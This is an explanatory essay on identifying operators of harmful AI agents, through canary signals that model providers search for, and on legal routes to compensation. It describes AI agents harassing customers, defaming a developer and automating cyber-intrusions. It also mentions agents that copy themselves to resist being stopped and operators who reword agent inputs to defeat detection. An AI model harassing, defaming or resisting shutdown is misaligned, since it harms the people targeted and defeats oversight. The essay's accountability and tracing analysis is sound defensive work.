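The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was easier to trace because the agent's provider found it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models, identified and disrupted the operation. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the intruders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of their work against about 30 organisations.

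Unlike Hugging Face, which started with a victim and had to find an operator, Anthropic already had the accounts and needed to identify the victims. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with government agencies.

A provider can do this only if it recognises the misuse from its model's inputs and outputs. An attempt to break into a company's network looks suspicious to an expert, but a reproachful message about a cancelled subscription looks like marketing. The provider won't know that the message is the ninth that day unless the retailer's software also sends the earlier ones to the model. The provider may also see only part of the activity. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's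 GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, which would have split the evidence between two companies.

Finding the account doesn't necessarily identify the person using it. Anthropic attributed the espionage with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A billing record alone can't establish that, so such an attribution must also rest on other intelligence.

Shambaugh was worse off than either company. No provider was searching on his behalf, and he had no access to one. MJ Rathbun's name and picture didn't help him identify the operator. A reader who ran the picture through an image search found Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

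Shambaugh thought of a good way to test anyone who claimed to be the operator. According to The Shamblog, he asked claimants to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which an impostor could not do. The operator could pass the test anonymously, which was useful for finding out what had gone wrong but would not have helped Shambaugh sue. When the operator came forward in mid-February, they called the agent a "social experiment", as reported in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

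### Planting a signal for the provider to find

The Hugging Face credentials connected the two inquiries because they were distinctive strings that came from the victim's side and ended up in evidence on the operator's side. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link deliberately by placing a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where an agent will read it, so that the model provider can later find it in its records.

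In the retailer's case, the customer would first complain to an authorised investigator, such as the police or the messaging platform's abuse team. The investigator would send the agent a reply from the customer's side of the conversation, perhaps asking about "return RMA-7T4Q19". The retailer's software passes each reply to the model, so the provider would record the code along with the time, session and account. The investigator would send the code and a narrow time window to every provider that might be serving the agent. Each provider would search the sessions active in that window for the code and look up the account behind any match.

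The retailer doesn't have to cooperate or even know about the search, and the agent doesn't have to be registered beforehand. The provider only has to search the sessions that were active at the time, so a more precise time reduces the work.

MJ Rathbun would have been fairly easy to test because it read and answered comments on GitHub. An investigator could have left a comment containing a code and sent the code to all the main providers. This would have worked even though the operator kept switching models, because whichever provider was serving the agent at the time would have had the code and the account.

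When an agent doesn't accept messages, the investigator has to predict where it will go next and put the canary there. If an agent is working its way through a company's staff directory, for example, the canary could go in the records of employees it hasn't reached yet. A wrong guess means the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

Sometimes there is no need to plant a passage, because Chocron and colleagues point out that any long enough passage will work if the agent read it and no other session in the window contained it. One of the customer's earlier replies might work, if the model provider still has the records. But if the retailer's agent never reads replies, nothing the customer writes will reach the model, and this method can't find the agent.

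### Matching several weak signals

A code is easy to search for, but a voice agent may mishear it, and an agent that summarises long conversations to save space may leave it out. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested signals that depend on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, the subject she keeps returning to or the way a web page is organised. These usually survive a summary or a translation. The provider finds them with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise each one.

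Many customers are angry, so a single signal of this kind can't identify a conversation, but a combination can. The investigator starts with a list of possible signals, picks *k* of them at random, works them into the replies and keeps the choice secret. The provider reports any session in which it detects at least *m* of the *k*. A list of 30 signals has 142,506 possible combinations of five.

Choosing *m* involves a trade-off. Suppose each signal occurs by chance in a tenth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others, and the provider's classifier detects a planted signal nine times out of ten. With five planted signals, the results would be as follows.

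| Signals required, out of five | Chance of finding the right conversation | Ordinary conversations that also match, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 4,095 |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 815 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 86 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 5 |
| 5 | 59.0% | Fewer than 1 |

Requiring three or four of the five signals looks best, because requiring all five would miss the right conversation two times in five, and requiring only one would match thousands of others. Real signals tend to occur together, so more innocent conversations will match than the table implies. An angry customer, for example, is also more likely to repeat herself.

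### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tried the method in three settings. For conversations, the closest to the retailer's case, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges with a language model and planted signals in the human side of some of them. For web browsing, they planted signals in pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For hacking, they built an agent and gave it fifteen practice puzzles that each required it to break into a mock website and find hidden text.

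Reference codes worked almost perfectly when nobody interfered. The search recovered every code that reached the model in a conversation or a hacking puzzle. On web pages, the agent's software could discard the code before the model read the page. Even when another language model extracted the page's content first, the best-placed visible codes reached the model more than 60% of the time.

They then tested signals of meaning and style against simulated operators who rewrite what their agents read to make the signals harder to find. Some operators reworded everything without knowing what to look for, while others knew the full list of possible signals but not which ones the investigator had chosen. The results below are for five planted signals.

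| Setting | Signals required | Found, no rewriting | Found, general rewording | Found, operator knew the list | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The fall to 19.2% is the most worrying result for the retailer's customers. A web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so some trace of a signal usually survives rewriting. A short chat message may contain the signal only once, so rewriting is more likely to remove it.

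Planting more signals helped. With nine in each conversation, the search still found 84.7% of the marked conversations after an operator who knew the list rewrote them. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the conversations, and in the hacking puzzles it cut the agent's success rate by more than half. Chocron and colleagues argue that this damage makes the method hard to defeat, because the signals are part of the information the agent needs to do its job.

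The argument is strongest for agents that have to understand exactly what they read, such as one trying to break into a computer, and weaker for agents that only have to keep pestering someone. For example, the retailer's agent could lose a quarter of the names and numbers in a customer's replies and still make her feel guilty about leaving.

The tests also have weaknesses that probably make the method look better than it is. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text to find signals in, and Chocron and colleagues did not run a comparison with equal lengths. They measured false matches in the hacking setting on only 150 sessions, so one more or one fewer false match would change the rate by 0.7 percentage points. Real customers' conversations may be more alike than the artificial ones, particularly if many customers are trying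 to cancel a subscription at the same time.

### Why a match is only a lead

Even with a false-match rate of 1.5%, most matches can be wrong, because the provider is searching for one conversation among many. If 10,000 sessions were active in the search window and one belonged to the agent that sent the messages, the search would match about 150 unrelated sessions and have a 96.4% chance of matching the agent's. Even when it did match the agent's session, any given match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one.

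The provider could apply a stricter rule. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine signals and required six, the false-match rate for conversations fell to 0.2%, or about 20 innocent sessions in 10,000, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. The investigator would have a much shorter list, with about a one-in-five chance that the right session wasn't on it. A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions in a window, and with a million, the strict rule would still produce about 2,000 innocent matches.

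One way to shorten the list is to test the agent again with a new random set of signals and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the errors were independent and each session belonged to a different account, two rounds at the looser setting would leave about two innocent accounts out of 10,000 and still find the right one 93% of the time. A single round at the strict setting would leave more innocent accounts and find the right one less often. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, since a long, rambling conversation is likely to match almost any set of signals. An account with thousands of sessions would also have many chances to match by accident. Even so, a second round seems well worth running if the agent is still sending messages.

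Even an exact match with a random code can point to the wrong person. The customer might paste the whole conversation into a chatbot to ask what she should do, and her session would then contain the code too. The code would also appear in her lawyer's session if he did the same, and in the messaging platform's spam filter if it used a language model. Signals on public pages can reach more bystanders. When Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the chat. Readers of The Shamblog suggested that, for Claude at least, the cause was a string that makes it refuse to continue, which people had posted all over MJ Rathbun's pages.

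The best check is to look at what the model wrote in the matching session. The customer's own chatbot session would contain advice to her, while the session behind the harassment should contain the messages she received, written shortly before they arrived. If the retailer's software had reworded them, the provider could still compare the number and timing of the messages. It could also look through the account's other sessions, where two hundred conversations with people trying to cancel subscriptions would be strong evidence that the account ran the retailer's agent.

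### Wrongful accusations and who may ask

Investigators made mistakes about third parties even in the well-documented Hugging Face case. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that on 30 July the company corrected its account of who had been involved. ExploitGym's maintainers had taken no part in running OpenAI's test. The agents had passed through an outside application labelled CyberGym, the name of another hacking test, but an unknown third party had set it up. Anyone who relied on the names would have wrongly blamed two groups of researchers.

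Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator, but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. He was probably right, since a few clues of that kind might fit hundreds of people, and an angry crowd is unlikely to check them all before blaming one.

Chocron and colleagues would let only authorised bodies send search requests to a provider, such as law enforcement agencies, platforms' abuse teams and companies that run internet infrastructure. Victims could not send requests directly. The provider would verify who was asking, limit the number of requests and record each one for audit. The search would run inside the provider's systems, so the investigator wouldn't see unrelated conversations. Each match would go to the provider's abuse process or the courts for review before anyone acted against the account.

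These rules would be easy to misuse if "authorised" includes every large platform. Amazon has an abuse team, but it also wants to know which of its visitors are other companies' shopping agents. If it could hide a signal in a product page and ask Anthropic or OpenAI whose agent had read it, it could use a safety measure to identify its competitors' customers. A government could do the same with a page that dissidents were likely to read, and the police could arrest a reader before any audit took place.

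Much of this danger comes from disclosing names, which often isn't necessary. If the customer only wants the messages to stop, the provider can warn the retailer or suspend the session without telling the platform who the retailer is. A platform's abuse team could be allowed to request these steps. Anyone who wanted a name would have to persuade a court with evidence of harm, not merely evidence that an agent had read a page.

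The strictness of the match should also depend on the consequences of a false one. A provider could reasonably send 20 operators a note asking them to check their agents, knowing that at most one of them was at fault. Suspending all 20 would punish at least 19 innocent businesses. Chocron and colleagues leave the threshold to the provider and the investigator, and want them to set it according to the harm a false match would do.

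The accused operator also needs a chance to answer. Chocron and colleagues would keep the request secret from the operator, which makes sense during the search because a dishonest operator could change its agent's behaviour. Once the search is over, the retailer should be able to see the evidence and produce its own records. Those records might show that an outsider had hijacked the agent, or that someone had stolen the retailer's account.

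The method also assumes that the provider is honest. In July, Hugging Face would have been asking OpenAI to search for OpenAI's own agents. Those agents ran in an internal research environment, so a search limited to customers' accounts might have missed them. OpenAI came forward voluntarily, but a company facing a lawsuit might search less eagerly. When the provider is also a suspect, an outside auditor should run the search or at least observe it.

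### Identifying the model is not enough

An investigator who doesn't know which provider to ask can send the request to all of them, but learning which model wrote the messages would be quicker. Watermarks and model fingerprints can sometimes identify the model.

A common type of watermark divides the model's vocabulary into two lists at each step and makes the model more likely to choose words from one of them. Suppose each list has half the vocabulary. In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would come from the favoured list. If a detector counts 140, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Retention messages are often short, though, and 14 words from the favoured list in a 20-word message would be much weaker evidence, because at least that many would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

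A fingerprint is a feature that distinguishes one model from others, such as its characteristic answers to a set of test questions. An investigator who can talk to the agent may be able to work out which model it runs on by asking it some of these questions.

Neither method identifies the retailer, because every company that uses the model gets the same watermark and the same fingerprint. Chocron and colleagues explain that watermarks and fingerprints appear in the model's output and describe the model, while a canary enters from outside and ends up in a record that also contains the account. A provider could in principle give each account its own watermark, but a short message has little room for one, and some harmful actions, such as deleting a database, produce no text for the victim to examine.

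Even identifying the model may not identify the provider. If only Anthropic serves the model, the investigator knows to contact Anthropic. If the model is open, any of several hosting companies might have served it, or the operator might have run it without one.

### Agents that have no provider

Investigators can't search a provider's records when the operator runs an open model on its own machines. No outside company receives the agent's calls, so there is no account to trace, and the only log is the one the operator keeps. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their method. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it couldn't rule out that the agent ran this way, and The Shamblog described agents like MJ Rathbun as running on a mix of commercial and open models.

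Chocron and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller than it sounds, because hosted models are more capable and take much less work to run. The espionage group and the operator who attacked the Mexican government both used commercial services, although they had strong reasons to hide. This is reasonable evidence that people committing difficult crimes will use hosted models, at least for now. The evidence is weaker for harassment, since a model doesn't have to be among the best to write a guilt-laden message, and open models keep improving.

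Running a model privately isn't suspicious in itself. Hugging Face had good reasons to analyse the attack with a model on its own machines, including keeping the stolen credentials in the log under its control. A rule requiring every model to run through a provider would have made that impossible, and it would have left providers holding a great deal of private text they don't need.

If an agent has no provider, the investigator has only accounts, payments and network addresses to follow. The retailer would still need a messaging account to reach its customers, and if it rented its machines, their owner would have a name and a payment record. But nobody is likely to spend weeks following those records over a few hundred unpleasant messages, so any compensation would have to come from someone other than the operator.

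## Compensating victims when no operator is found or able to pay

Suppose the customer who received the unsigned messages needed treatment for anxiety, and the treatment and lost wages cost her $3,000. Ordinarily she would sue the operator, but the lawsuit can fail in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

| What goes wrong | Example | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is unknown | Nobody has connected the messages to the retailer | A name |
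| The operator is known but out of reach | The retailer is in a country that won't enforce her court's judgment | A court with power over it |
| The operator is known but can't pay | The retailer is a company with $200 in the bank | Money |
| The operator has abandoned the agent | The retailer has closed, but its agent still runs on a prepaid account | Anyone to answer for the agent or stop it |

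Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. This can happen when an operator dies, disappears or releases the agent on purpose. Some platforms already offer agents that have no activity log or off switch and copy themselves when someone tries to stop them.

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an agent harming someone after its operator had left for good. MJ Rathbun doesn't count, because its operator was still around and eventually came forward. An abandoned agent needs a computer and usually a paid model account, so it tends to last only as long as somebody's card or prepaid balance does, and the billing record may lead to the former operator. An agent that earns its own cryptocurrency could last longer and be harder to trace.

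### Asking a court for a name

If the operator is unknown, the customer can ask a court to order another company to identify it. English courts do this through Norwich Pharmacal orders, named after a 1974 case. Norwich Pharmacal held a patent on a chemical used in animal feed and knew that other firms were importing it without permission, but only the customs authorities knew which ones. The House of Lords ruled that anyone who gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing, even innocently, must help the victim identify the wrongdoer. The customer could seek an order against the messaging platform and then, if necessary, against the model provider. She would have to show that she was arguably wronged and needs the operator's name, and she would normally pay the companies' costs.

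In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and subpoena the company that has the defendant's name. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts first apply a test from *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey case. The plaintiff must try to notify the speaker, specify the offending statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to stay anonymous. Shambaugh could have tried such a lawsuit to learn who opened MJ Rathbun's GitHub account. An operator who resisted on free-speech grounds would be treating the agent's post as their own speech, which would make it awkward to disown later.

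Each order reveals only what one company knows, so the customer might need a second order against the owner of a rented server and a third against a payment company. The legal fees could easily exceed her $3,000.

### Naming another company or paying

A rule that makes a company pay if it can't name someone else who is responsible would give it a reason to keep better records. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive contains such a rule. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they weren't careless.

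The victim claims first against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim against the company that stored and shipped the product. If she can't identify any such business in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't do so within one month becomes liable. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads consumers to think it is the seller.

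This rule would help someone harmed by a faulty agent that she bought from a reseller. It would help the retailer's customer much less, because it follows the chain of companies that supplied the product and she doesn't know which product harmed her. The messaging platform carried the messages but didn't supply the agent, so it wouldn't have to identify anyone to her or compensate her.

If she did find the retailer, the directive could help her, because a company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer and could be liable for an agent it built. The developer of a defective model inside that agent could be liable too. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a commercial product from it is not.

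The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. Once the customer presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if the customer shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

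The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so a retailer that never kept a log might avoid the penalty for withholding one. Britain's rule for company cars is stricter about missing records. The customer would still have to show that the messages came from the retailer's agent.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used for business are excluded. The customer's anxiety would qualify if a doctor diagnosed it. A customer who was merely upset, or who paid for another month because of the messages, would have no claim, and neither would PocketOS for its lost database.

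### When the culprit is one of several

Sometimes a victim can narrow the search to a few companies but no further. American courts have two doctrines for this, both from California.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The court held both men liable unless one could show that the pellet wasn't his. This was fair enough, since both had been careless towards the victim and both were in court.

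Suppose the customer knows that one of three providers served the model that wrote the messages she received. *Summers* doesn't fit, because two of the providers had nothing to do with her and offering a model to the public isn't careless in itself. It would fit better if two marketing firms had both used badly instructed agents to message her and she couldn't tell which firm's messages had made her ill.

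*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that harmed some of their daughters years later. About 200 companies had made it, and the plaintiff couldn't discover whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) confirmed that no company has to pay a missing company's share.

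Say three providers serve 40%, 20% and 15% of the agents that could have written the messages, and the other 25% run on their operators' own machines. The providers would pay the customer $1,200, $600 and $450. She would lose the remaining $750.

Dividing damages by market share is easy to calculate, but AI models are a poor analogy for DES. DES was the same drug whoever made it, so each company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Models and their providers' safeguards differ. Many courts refused to apply *Sindell* to asbestos products for a similar reason, because some were much more dangerous than others. The retailer's instructions may also have caused the customer's harm, and they have nothing to do with market share. The DES records had been lost over decades, but the AI providers may still have theirs, so ordering a search would make more sense than dividing the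 damages.

The situation closest to *Sindell* is several hosting companies serving the same open model, since they all supply identical weights. But if the weights are defective, the victim probably knows who developed them and can sue the developer.

### Insurance and a fund for untraced agents

Knowing whom to sue doesn't help a victim if the defendant can't pay. The threat of a lawsuit also deters such a defendant less, because a company with $200 loses the same amount whether a court awards $3,000 or $3 million. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Drivers seldom have enough cash to pay for a serious crash either, as Pearson points out, so the law makes them buy insurance. In Britain the insurer must usually pay the victim even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver.

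A similar rule for agents that contact the public would help when the operator is poor, or when it is abroad but its insurer is within reach. But the risk is hard to price, the actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, because agents leave a thin audit trail and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Insurers also rely heavily on a customer's past claims to set premiums, and Pearson warns that an agent able to shed its history would also escape its high premiums. Insuring the operator for all its agents would avoid much of that problem, although the operator could still start a new company.

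Liability insurance doesn't help a victim when nobody can find the policyholder. For road accidents, Britain has the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which every company selling compulsory motor insurance must join and help fund. A person injured by an untraced driver applies to the Bureau, which investigates and, if the claim succeeds, pays roughly what a court would have awarded against the driver. Applicants who disagree with its decision can go to an arbitrator. The Bureau pays for property damage only if the same accident seriously injured someone, because otherwise people who scraped their own cars could blame a driver who fled.

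A fund for victims of untraced agents would face far more fraudulent claims than one for road injuries. A road injury leaves medical evidence and is painful to fake, but anyone can generate a few hundred abusive messages and send them to themselves. The fund would have to require independent evidence, such as platform records and a diagnosis, and refuse most small claims. The customer with $3,000 in losses might qualify, but most people the retailer's agent had pestered would not.

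The fund would also need contributors, most obviously model providers and messaging platforms, which would pass the cost on to honest operators. People who run open models on their own machines would contribute nothing unless the levy also covered platforms or hardware. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases in which nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent.

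Compulsory insurance works better than a compensation fund when the operator is known, because an insurer can charge careless companies more. A fund does not deter carelessness, so it makes sense only as a last resort for victims of unknown operators and abandoned agents.

### A corporation run by AI

Another way to guarantee payment is to attach money to the agent itself. Maritime law does something like this with ships. Pearson cites Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, who explains that a court can arrest and sell a ship even if its owner is insolvent, unknown or beyond the court's reach. Unlike a ship, though, a copy of the retailer's agent is worth almost nothing.

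Arbel and colleagues would therefore give agents a legal entity that has assets. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that people own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

To set up an A-corp for its retention agent, the retailer would disclose to a registry that it owns the A-corp. Any later sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. The A-corp would receive a number and a digital certificate with a matching secret key. The retailer would give the key to a managing AI, which could spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts. The managing AI could issue narrower permissions to its helpers, and a bank or messaging platform would check each signature and permission against the registry.

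Anything an AI does with the A-corp's credentials counts as the A-corp's act. An ordinary employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp can't make that argument about an AI helper, because the law doesn't recognise the helper as a separate party. The customer would sue the A-corp by its number, and the court could take its assets.

The A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues defend this limited liability partly because it encourages owners to register, and partly because making them pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter it. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if the owners gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or used the A-corp for fraud. Owners who ordered the harm or negligently created the system that caused it would be liable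 in their own right.

The assets are also supposed to provide thick identity, the grouping of AIs by their goals. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so Arbel and colleagues expect a managing AI to protect the A-corp's assets and share control only with AIs that have the same goals. An A-corp that chose its helpers badly would waste its money and go out of business. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and courts could identify them without looking inside a model. This is speculative, and it depends on AIs planning far enough ahead to take a company's future into account. Compensation doesn't depend on it, since a court can seize an A-corp's bank balance whatever the AI's goals are.

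Customers and lenders might prefer to deal with registered agents, but Arbel and colleagues don't think this preference would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. Some agents will falsely claim to be registered, some of their customers will want anonymity too, and others won't bother to check. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to register and businesses to verify them. A business that failed to verify an agent might share liability for the harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

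Governments have started to consider entities like this. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company" that Delaware would test for 30 months under official supervision. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately funded, and the company would have to keep a log of its activities. The owner would become liable for the company's debts if they underfunded it or used it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are promoting their own project, but a log, a funding duty and a named owner cover much of what a victim needs.

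Argentina's government sent Congress a looser proposal on 29 May 2026, for companies run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), where Arbel and his colleagues summarise their own scheme, criticises the bill for requiring little more than the word "Automatizada" in the company's name. The company's assets would be used to compensate for harm its agents cause, but without keys or disclosed owners a victim might never learn which company to sue. The Next Web (2026) also reports the criticism that a promoter's unlimited liability may offer little protection once the company makes decisions nobody fully understands. The government presented its reform of company law to a Senate committee on 24 June, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026).

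### Registration in three tiers

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering the agents themselves and hopes that registration need not be compulsory. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which at least makes its existence visible to the legal system. Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes and gives the people behind it legal protections, including limited liability. Courts could remove limited liability by piercing the veil.

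Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees that a fixed sum will be available to pay claims. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would hold the bond. The agent would also adopt rules for resolving disputes, set out in a Ricardian contract, which is an agreement that both people and software can read. If the retailer's agent had a $50,000 bond and 200 customers each won $500, the bond would pay half of what they were owed.

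Werbach expects registration to give insurers information they now lack. Insurance would then become cheaper and attract more operators, whose records would improve the pricing further. This is plausible for companies that want insurance, but a dishonest operator would choose the lowest tier or none, and the victims of dishonest operators are the most likely to go unpaid. Werbach also wants a decentralised registry on a blockchain, while Arbel and colleagues think a blockchain would, if anything, get in the way, because blockchains were designed to work anonymously and without the state.

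Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, supports the general approach, arguing that the law needs systems for making and applying rules, including registration for agents, as well as the rules themselves. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more sceptical of treating agents as legal actors. They argue that ordinary software engineering already constrains AI agents, in some ways better than the law disciplines human agents. Arbel and colleagues cite them for the view that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy agents.

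### Thin shells and agents that never register

Limited liability could leave some victims worse off than they are now. If a retailer runs the agent itself and owes 200 customers $500 each, it must use all its assets, if necessary, to pay the $100,000. If it moves the agent into an A-corp that has only $20,000, each customer may get $100.

Taxi owners divided their fleets among thinly funded corporations long before AI agents existed. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab ran over a pedestrian. Its owner had allegedly split his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone was not enough to make him personally liable. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases found that courts pierced the corporate veil, making shareholders liable for a corporation's debts, in roughly 40%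 of them. Courts did so less often in cases about accidents and other wrongs than in cases about broken contracts.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts should be much less tolerant of such manoeuvres by A-corps, and that lawmakers could abolish the owners' limited liability if it caused problems. The retailer would also be directly liable if it had written careless instructions. These are good answers, but they leave the victim to bring a second lawsuit. Requiring minimum insurance, based on how many people the agent contacts, would protect her sooner.

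An operator might also set up hundreds of A-corps and let each fail in turn. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding them would discourage this, and point out that AT&T doesn't create millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Pearson answers that such a structure would disrupt AT&T's complicated operations, while a lone agent may have no such operations to disrupt. An agent could also pay someone without assets to open accounts for it, leaving victims to sue a person who can't compensate them.

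Agents that never register are a bigger gap. An A-corp needs a human owner at the start, so it can't compensate victims of an agent that never had a traceable one. If the owner registered properly and later died, the A-corp's money could still compensate victims. Pearson expects registration to cover mainly agents that were already mostly law-abiding. She proposes that sellers of computing power and payment companies refuse to serve unregistered agents, to make it harder to operate outside the system.

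Broughel objects in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that such a rule falls on everyone the agent deals with rather than on the agent itself. His title alludes to a US programme that critics accused of pressing banks to drop lawful but unpopular businesses. A cloud company that faced liability for any unregistered agent might likewise turn away customers who merely looked risky, such as a student experimenting with new software. Limiting the duty to agents that move large sums or contact many strangers would make this less likely, but it would also prevent less harm.

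### Making the provider pay by default

A simpler rule would make the model provider pay whenever the operator doesn't. Providers are few, mostly solvent and easier to find than their customers. They hold the account records, and the prospect of paying would give them a reason to check who their customers are.

Suppose a provider with a million accounts is liable for harms caused by operators nobody can identify, and these operators cause 100 harms a year at $5,000 each. The provider would owe $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per account. Checking every customer at $2 each would cost $2 million, so paying the claims would be cheaper. But if 90 of those harms came from 20,000 accounts whose agents message strangers, checking only those accounts would cost $40,000 and could avoid up to $450,000 in claims. Liability would therefore push the provider to check only the riskier accounts.

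The objection, as with the proposals to make developers liable, is that the provider would have to pay because of things it can't control, including whether the retailer will be solvent next year. It might respond by refusing small businesses or reading far more of its customers' private text. Higher prices would lead some operators to run open models on their own machines, leaving victims with no provider to sue.

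A narrower rule would avoid much of this. The provider would pay, up to a cap, only if the victim showed that the provider's model had produced the harmful act and the provider couldn't name an operator whose identity it had checked. This would be fair because the provider can control whether it records its customers' names. An operator abroad could appoint a local representative to accept claims, and the provider would be liable if it had served a high-risk account without one. If the operator were known but couldn't pay, compulsory insurance should pay instead, because providers can't easily judge the finances of every business that rents a model.

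The customer would still have to find the right provider. If the agent ran on its operator's own machine, there would be no provider, and only a fund could pay.
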